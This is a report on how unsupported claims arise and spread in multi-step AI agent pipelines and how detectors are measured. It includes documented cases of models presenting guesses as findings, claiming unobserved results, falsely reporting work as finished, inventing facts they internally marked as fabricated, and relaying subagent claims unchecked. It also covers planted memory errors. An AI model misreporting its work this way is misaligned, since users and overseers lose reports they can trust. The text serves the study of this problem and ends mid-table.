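# Unsupported claims in multi-step AI agent work: how they spread, how they are detected, and how many detectors miss

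## What is an unsupported claim, and what is a miss rate?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as web search or code execution. Each step builds on text from earlier steps. When one step states something without support, later steps may treat it as settled and reason from it, so the final report sounds confident even though part of its basis is unsupported. Developers try to catch such statements with detectors. A detector can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. It flags some claims as unsupported, and its miss rate is the share of unsupported claims that it fails to flag.

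### Agents, steps and handoffs

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each round of this loop is a step, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide into a thought, an action and an observation. The full ordered record of steps is a trajectory. Their collection, *AgentHallu*, contains 693 recorded agent runs, with an average of 7.6 steps per trajectory. A handoff is the point where the output of one step becomes the input of the next. A single agent has a handoff at every round because the model rereads its own earlier text.

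Handoffs are easier to see when several agents divide the work, which the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* calls "agentic AI". In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents to answer questions about company finances. A researcher agent extracts figures from filings with the US securities regulator. An analyst agent computes changes and ratios from the researcher's output alone, a writer agent turns the result into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer agent checks the prose for internal consistency. At each handoff, the agents pass on only text, without the source documents, a confidence score, or provenance (a record of where a claim came from and what evidence supports it).

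Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was really $63.1 billion.

| Handoff | What passes | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion | The filing with the true figure |
| Analyst to writer | The same figure, plus a rise of 8.3% on the year | Any mark that the rise rests on an unchecked number |
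| Writer to reviewer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion, reflecting supply chain disruptions | Any evidence about causes |
| Reviewer to reader | Approval of the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned | The fact that the reviewer never saw a source |

The reviewer worked as designed. It could check only whether the text was internally consistent, and it was. Anthropic would class this pipeline as a workflow rather than an agent because code fixes the order of the calls in advance, but in both workflows and agents, each call works on text from earlier calls. Anthropic also suggests putting programmatic checks, which it calls gates, between calls, but the basic version of this pipeline has none.

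### False, unsupported, unverified, hallucinated

A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The writer's sentence about Boeing contains at least three: the level of costs, the size of the rise and the reason for it. People make four different complaints about such claims and often treat the complaints as one.

A claim is false when the world is otherwise. Boeing's costs were not $71.2 billion, so that claim is false, whatever anyone had read.

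A claim is unsupported when the available evidence does not establish it. If a writer has no information about causes, "reflecting supply chain disruptions" is unsupported, though it may be true. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Even a correct guess would be unsupported. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses the term "factual hallucinations" for details in a summary that are correct about the world but cannot be inferred from the document.

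A claim is unverified when nobody has checked it against evidence. The researcher's cost figure is unverified when it reaches the analyst, and it would be even if it were correct. Checking may show that an unverified claim had good support.

"Hallucination" is the most loosely used of the four words. In this report, it means a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources don't support. For example, when OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

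Researchers disagree on that last definition. OpenAI reserves the word "hallucination" for plausible statements that are false, so the lucky birthday guess doesn't count. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, instead judges a summary against the passage it summarizes. If the passage says that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination, although it is true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts correct output as hallucination when nothing in the model's training data supports it. An earlier review, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), tried to separate the two standards by calling agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality".

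Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty ("I am not sure, but maybe"), and 4 said that their own work had done so.

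*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the reference first, then judging each claim true, false or unknown against it. In its example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is correct about the world but an error when judged against the passage. Likewise, a claim is supported or unsupported only relative to a stated body of evidence. This is useful in agent work because nobody at a handoff has the truth available to check a claim against, but somebody could have the source document, such as a filing.

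The definition also changes what counts as a miss. Liu and colleagues' *AgentHallu* labels a trajectory as hallucinated when its final answer differs from the correct answer. A trajectory that reaches the right answer through a lucky guess therefore counts as sound, and a detector that flags the guess is scored as raising a false alarm.

### Counting what a detector misses

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported. A detector flags 40 of those 50, along with 19 supported claims. Every measure needed here can be calculated from the two-by-two table of these counts.

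| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
| Supported | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (rightly passed) | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Formula | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | unsupported ÷ all claims | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Miss rate | missed ÷ unsupported | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ supported | 19 ÷ 950 = 2% |
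| Precision | caught ÷ flagged | 40 ÷ 59 = 68% |
| Residual rate | missed ÷ all claims | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |

Research papers usually report recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, instead of the miss rate. Recall is the share of unsupported claims a detector catches, 80% here, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Papers usually call the false-alarm rate the false positive rate.

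The residual rate equals prevalence times miss rate (5% × 20% = 1%) if someone removes or repairs every flagged claim. Because prevalence affects both the residual rate and precision, the miss rate alone is not enough to judge whether a detector is a sufficient safeguard.

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Readers easily mistake it for a measure of coverage, but a cautious detector can score very well on it while flagging little. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared automatic checks for invented numbers in financial text with human labels on 50 samples. One check had a precision of 95.1% but missed 46.6% of what it was meant to detect, so a flag from it was much more informative than the absence of one.

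### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each claim a score rather than a yes or no, and someone chooses the threshold at which a claim is flagged. A threshold that flags more claims reduces misses but adds false alarms. Reducing both at once requires a detector whose scores better separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) shows how badly the scores of correct and wrong answers can overlap. Its method reads a small model's internal activity as the model processes an answer, and scores the answer by how far that activity lies along a direction computed from 50 example questions. Higher scores suggest correct answers. Over 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from a science test, correct answers averaged +0.0255 and wrong ones −0.0084, with a standard deviation of about 0.048 around each average, which is larger than the gap between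 the averages. If both groups follow bell curves, as the paper approximates, a rule that flags every answer scoring below the threshold has the following trade-off.

| Threshold | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 81% | 6% |
| 0 | 43% | 30% |
| +0.05 | 11% | 70% |

This test measures how well a detector catches wrong answers rather than unsupported claims, but the miss rate is calculated the same way. The same detector can have a miss rate of 81% or 11% depending on its threshold, so a miss rate means very little without the threshold and the false-alarm rate.

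Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and their users leave the threshold at the default of 0.5. That default is appropriate when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). In the worked case, supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nineteen to one, so the default is hard to justify.

### Why accuracy, F1 and AUC are not miss rates

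Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The detector in the worked case gets 971 of 1,000 right, or 97.1%. A detector that flags nothing gets 950 right, or 95%. The first detector catches four-fifths of the unsupported claims and the second catches none, but their accuracy differs by only 2.1 points because most of the claims are supported.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts check 1,161 genuine peer reviews of machine-learning papers against the papers. The experts found hallucinated statements in 20 reviews, a prevalence of 1.7%. The researchers then ran several detectors on the same reviews. The accuracy and F1 columns below are calculated from their counts.

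| Detector | Missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 20 | 0 | 98.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 3 | 3 | 99.5% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for the task | 0 | 252 | 78.3% | 0.14 |

The detector that missed nothing ranks last on accuracy, twenty percentage points below flagging nothing at all. Its false alarms are a real drawback, but it cut the number of reviews to check from 1,161 to 272 without losing any of the 20 bad ones. An editor who wanted to find every bad review might well choose it.

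F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the usual remedy for the accuracy problem. It equals twice the number of unsupported claims caught, divided by the sum of twice the number caught, the misses and the false alarms. The formula leaves out the 931 correctly passed claims, so a detector that flags nothing scores zero. But F1 doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, because it adds the two together. The detector in the worked case has an F1 of 0.73 and a miss rate of 20%. A detector that caught all 50 unsupported claims but raised 37 false alarms would have the same F1 and a miss rate of zero. One that caught only 30, with 2 false alarms, would also have the same F1, but its miss rate would be 40%.

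*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, computes F1 at the threshold that works best on a validation sample. A deployed system may use a different threshold, so its F1 may differ.

An averaged score does not directly give a miss rate. Liu and colleagues' *AgentHallu* reports a "macro-recall" of 73.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge of whole trajectories. Macro-recall averages the success rates on hallucinated and sound trajectories, so this score does not imply a miss rate of 26.8%. The same table gives an accuracy of 70.6%, and the collection contains 443 hallucinated trajectories and 250 sound ones. Combining these figures with the macro-recall gives a miss rate of about 36% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

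The most common measure in research on detectors is AUC (or AUROC), the area under the curve that plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary metric. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) does too, on the grounds that AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and is less sensitive to prevalence than the main alternative. Those are fair reasons for comparing methods by AUC before anyone has chosen a threshold. But a miss rate depends on the threshold, so AUC can't supply one. All three rows of the threshold table above, for example, belong to one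 detector with a single AUC of 0.69.

A detector can rank items well and still miss most of what it should catch if its threshold is badly set. On *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, a detector called LASTED has an AUC of 0.81. At the default threshold of 0.5, it misses 88% of the generated images because nearly all its scores, for both real and generated images, fall below 0.5.

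Some researchers fix the false-alarm rate and report recall, the share of hallucinations the detector catches at that rate. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the miss rate. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports recall at a 10% false-alarm rate alongside AUC. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) allows a false-alarm rate of up to 30% and reports a detector that catches 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions. On the easiest set, the detector still misses 12% of hallucinations despite a high AUC of 0.90.

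## How do unsupported claims get into an agent's work, and how common are they?

The worked case above assumed that 5% of an agent's claims were unsupported. Real figures vary with the task, the model and the counting method, from a few percent of work sessions to most of the sentences in a report. Unsupported claims can enter when a model guesses where it lacks knowledge, misreads a page it has retrieved, makes up a result when a tool call returns nothing, infers more than a source establishes, or accepts the report of a subagent (another agent to which it has given part of the job).

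### Guessing where knowledge is missing

A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not it has learned the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and three co-authors) traces this to training and scoring. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling errors fade as the data grow because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to learn a stranger's birthday. If the date appears at most once in the data, the model has little basis for preferring it to the other 364, yet some date is still the most likely continuation of "was born on". This would happen even if every sentence in the training data were true.

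Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

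The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models this second way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described its original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without web search. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. Alongside the net score, the firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

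hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

Rates differ widely among leading models. On Artificial Analysis's current list, the lowest rate is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort works out to about 57%.

These percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, answers 79% of all questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The other 9% are partial answers and refusals. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%.

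The older GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. An article on the website Live in the Future instead divided 86% by 57% and reported 1.51 confidently wrong answers for every correct one.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%. A model can also learn more and still make more false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, gives results on the public part of the same test. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Both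 can rise if a model declines fewer questions.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked several models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented by the researchers. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where an invented title leaves no consistent trace but an obscure real one leaves just enough to make a guess worthwhile. This is a problem for agents because people often send them to look up obscure items.

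A model sometimes guesses even when it has some sign that it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic used automated summaries to inspect more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found "a surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally. Anthropic also examined transcripts that its monitors had flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some of these transcripts, the model was inventing facts while its internal activity represented them as fabrications.

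### Misreading a retrieved page

Web search lets an agent look facts up instead of relying on memory, and HalluHard tests whether this removes most guesses. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

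A judging system built around GPT-5 mini then extracts individual claims and looks up the cited sources. It searches up to five times per claim and reads full texts, including PDFs, whereas older checkers used only search-engine snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work can't be found or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. This is close to this report's definition of an unsupported claim, because a true statement with the wrong source still fails. For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist.

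| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, web search lowers the rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on law, but only by two or three points, which could well be chance. The averages are a little odd because they mix shares of claims with shares of whole programming responses. Both models are also about a year old, and Fan and colleagues chose hard, specialized questions, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use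 today.

When a model can search, its typical error is to cite a real, relevant source for something the source doesn't contain. On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's share of claims with a missing or wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, Opus 4.5's rates were 7.0% and 29.5%. In one example, a model wrote that a test called SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires that the answers not change over time, but a reader who only checked that the link worked would miss the error.

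These rates depend on an automated judge. On about 120 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. The two annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge's agreement on content is respectable, but an error rate of around one in eight could shift a measured rate of 30% by several points.

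### Filling in for a tool call that returned nothing

Some of those content errors may come from papers the model couldn't open, rather than papers it misread. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and that the models they tested couldn't open PDFs directly from links in their search results. A model that can't open a paper still has a title, perhaps an abstract, and an instruction to give details with citations. It can report that it couldn't read the paper, or it can guess at details the paper would be likely to contain.

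Anthropic has published two cases from its own offices that show related failures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic released in June to a small group of vetted partners, draws on a sample of 886 day-to-day uses by staff. In one, an employee was looking for bugs in a system that stores customers' credentials. Claude suspected that the system might confuse two stored credentials with the same name. It opened a test session but did nothing in it. It then reported as a finding that the system's choice of credential was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests might go through with another's credentials. When the employee asked for proof, Claude checked the session and found no events. It conceded that "indeterminate" implied an observation, when "we never looked".

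The other case is subtler because the tool did return something. While monitoring a software release, Claude searched the logs for one type of error and correctly found none. It then reported "no error signal at all", although 77,000 errors were accumulating under other names. The empty result supported only the claim that this search found nothing, which is much narrower than what Claude reported.

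### Inferring beyond the source

The monitoring case is also an inference that went beyond its evidence, so the categories overlap here. The purest form of such an inference is the remark about supply chain disruptions in Singh and Pawar's Boeing example. The writer agent added a cause, as a human analyst might, although it had not lost or misread any information.

Such claims are hard to count separately because HalluHard puts claims that misread a source in the same class as claims that overstate it, since the source fails to support either. They are also hard to spot, because part of the sentence is usually true and the citation is usually real. In the credentials case, too, the system's design gave some reason to suspect a collision, but the report presented the suspicion as fact.

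### Accepting a subagent's report

When an agent delegates, it gets back a summary of work it didn't see. During the investigation of the faulty release, Claude listed an alert as part of the incident because a subagent had done so. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change that supposedly caused it. The subagent's line gave the time, so Claude could have noticed the contradiction, but it checked only after the user questioned the alert.

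Opus 5 appears to have the same weakness, though the evidence is rather indirect. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal discussions and asked it to look for important omissions in the draft. Mythos 5 replied that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study such settings in future. It didn't publish a rate, so the finding is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how often.

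### Counts from day-to-day use

In the review of 886 uses, Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and then grouped the results. Of the five groups it describes, the largest by far is stating an unverified guess as fact, with 41 cases. Another group has 16 false reports that work was finished or verified. A third has 3 cases in which the model invented details it had never observed, including the empty test session.

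The 4.6% figure (41 of 886) is a share of uses, each of which may contain hundreds of claims. It is probably an undercount, because the search was for glaring cases that a colleague would question, and it could easily have missed a guess that happened to be right or that nobody questioned. Claude itself was the detector, and Anthropic gives no miss rate for it.

Anthropic staff who tried Opus 5 before its release also reported overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up and often followed by theatrical retractions. Outside testers reported much the same. Yet Opus 5 got a nearly perfect score on Anthropic's formal test of overconfidence, which checks whether a model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command that could change something. That is worth testing, but a model that passes can still make unsupported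 claims. According to Mythos 5's review of the draft, the section on pilot use also understated internal measurements of confident claims that were later retracted.

These counts describe models from last summer. Anthropic has since released newer ones, most recently those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Which agent introduces the error

A developer who finds an unsupported sentence in a multi-agent system's final report also wants to know where it came from. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of such sentences in three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.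 MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

The method compares each agent's output with that agent's own input, which it assumes is correct so that inherited mistakes aren't counted against the agent. For a given sentence, a judge model (again GPT-5 mini) collects every input passage that supports it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge sets aside passages without citations. If the rest don't fully support the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited input. Finally, the judge checks whether the sentence's own citations are missing or incomplete.

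Only the hallucinations are unsupported claims in the strict sense. In the other three errors, the agent's input supported the claim, but a reader can't trace it to a source.

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 research tasks and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent per task. They then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports backwards until they found an agent that had made an error.

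| System and agent | Sampled sentences with an error | Hallucinations among those errors | Share of final-report errors traced to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9% | 31% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q researcher | 70.8% | 79% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8% | 0% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | 61.6% | 78% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent researcher | 46.6% | 92% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5% | most | 100% |
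| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50.0% | most | 0% |

The orchestrator introduces most of the errors that reach the reader, even in the two systems where it is among the most careful agents. This is partly because it writes or edits the final text, while much of what the researcher agents write is never included. The tracing method also makes this result more likely, because it starts from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% for AI-Q is therefore best read as the share of faulty sentences in which the orchestrator made an error, whether or not another agent had made one earlier.

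Researcher agents invent content more often than orchestrators do. Multiplying the first two columns for AI-Q gives hallucinations in about 56% of the researcher's sentences and about 10% of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this difference comes more from the models than from the roles, since AI-Q and MS-Agent both reserve their strongest model for the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations are the main type of error at every stage. They make up 95% of the errors in its final reports, and are typically precise, made-up statistics attributed to sources that don't contain them. Running one system with the same strong model in every role would settle whether the model or the role matters more, but nobody has done this yet.

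The error rate also depends on the task. Among agents that summarize one document at a time, MS-Agent, using the very small GPT-5 nano, made errors in 0.9% of its summary sentences, and TrajectoryKit in 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher, which summarizes all the results of a search together, made errors in 62.0%. Even a weak model can stay close to the source when it summarizes a single page, but errors are more common when a model has to combine several pages or cites a page it has seen only in part.

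The study also shows why a count of bad citations is a poor guide to the number of unsupported claims. In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources adequately supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent's. But hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors and about 11% of MS-Agent's. If those proportions hold for all the failing sentences, roughly 13% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with 8% in MS-Agent's, so MS-Agent would have invented less despite its worse citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of the original documents.

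Errors by the judge affect all of these figures. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict matched the human verdict 76% of the time, and people agreed with it about where an error began in 75% of the relevant cases.

Hirsch and colleagues used the diagnosis to try two simple repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the raw extracts behind them, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Over 50 tasks, each repair raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 64% to about 70% without reducing report quality. The gain is promising but uncertain, because the standard errors are around four points. After the second repair, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

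## How does an unsupported claim pass from step to step, and does the problem grow?

Once an unsupported claim is in an agent's text, later steps can repeat it, build on it, reword it, correct it or drop it. The problem grows if steps add and build on such claims faster than they correct or drop them.

### Snowballing inside one answer

The early evidence comes from single answers and predates the common use of agents. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before working through the question. GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.9%.

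After giving a wrong answer, the models tried to justify it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, for example, and offered 13 × 745 = 9677 as proof (the product is 9685). When shown its own false justifications in a new session, without the original answer, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong, and GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own. So most of these mistakes didn't come from missing knowledge. Models learn to continue a text coherently, so a model that has given a wrong answer continues by arguing for it.

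Asking the models to "think step by step" before answering removed many of the errors, including all of those about senators. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed falsehood about 95% of the time. These rates are only of historical interest, because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't solve in a single step, and both models are long out of date.

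The same thing can happen over many steps, because an agent rereads its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their context contained their own past errors. Prompting them to check their work didn't fully fix this. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that is practical only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarizing this line of research, reports that the effect doesn't depend on model size but disappears in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

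That is encouraging, since most leading models now work this way. But the tasks were lookups and sums, which a model can redo on its own. Extra reasoning is less likely to help with a claim about the world if an earlier step didn't pass on the evidence.

### Losing the source and the doubt

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's uncertainty disappears when one step passes its output to the next. An agent may only slightly prefer one search query, or one reading of a figure, over another. The next step receives only the agent's choice, so a near-tie looks the same as a firm decision. The format can also make the choice seem more reliable, because a filled-in field looks validated and a complete tool call looks ready to run. The next step can still judge what it receives, but it can't recover the alternatives the earlier step considered.

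The paper is mainly an argument, supported by a small experiment. Shi and colleagues had a very small model answer each question several times and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. They could predict that uncertainty better from the model's internal activity than from its answer, a confidence score or a description of its doubts. A system could therefore pass on some of this uncertainty, but only with access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

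Even when a step records its doubt, that doubt is often lost in later steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous call's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 details survived to the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays. The name of the city always survived. Half of the hedges were gone after one relay, and half of the quotations and percentages were gone within three.

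No real pipeline has 100 relays, and the instruction encouraged the model to leave things out. But the hedges disappeared early enough that a pipeline of three or four agents could easily lose them too. One hedged claim in the article was a councilman's argument that the budget was "likely to increase". Without the hedge and the attribution, his prediction reads as a fact.

### More certain wording

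Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds, even when a model is told to keep the meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model then decided which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, but the rewrite presented it as the cause.

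Depending on the model, between 30% and 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On radiology sentences, the effect grew as a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain barely changed. On scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite.

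Larger models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. Three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, removed most of the tendency to overstate, but about 40% of the rewrites still made findings sound more or less certain than the original did. The judge's individual verdicts are rather noisy, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, but the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did.

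Summaries can overstate a finding's scope as well as its certainty. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared older models' summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries of the same articles. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion.

In longer chains, however, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that levels of confidence converged. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident, and relayed each one 100 times. The tentative versions became more assertive and the confident ones less so, until all ten were close to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. So relaying doesn't always make a text sound more certain. But the result is hardly better for a later step that has to decide what to check, because a guess and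 an established fact end up stated with much the same confidence.

### Memory and repetition

Many agents save notes to a memory and retrieve them in later sessions. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose memory wrongly labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks which photos show frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo. Checking the answer against the cited record would not reveal the error, because the two agree.

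To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in the memory of such an assistant, mostly by altering the records that held a needed fact. They then let the conversation continue and asked the question again. Because any change to a model's input can alter its later output, they also ran a control that reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. The assistant gave 267 wrong answers after the errors were planted. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them, and another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in the control. The errors did the most harm when no other record held the fact.

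Deleting a bad record may not remove the error, because some agents distil general rules from their past runs and store those too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that a faulty rule shapes the next runs, and the agent may then distil the same fault from those runs into a new rule. If somebody deletes the original rule, the rules derived from it remain. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an early error stored as an assumption can later reappear as apparent corroboration.

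In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) directly tested whether models mistake repetition for corroboration. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each with one or more news reports that stated the claim. Each report carried the name of a different invented outlet. Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims.

| False claims accepted | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, plus a note that they share one source |
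|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

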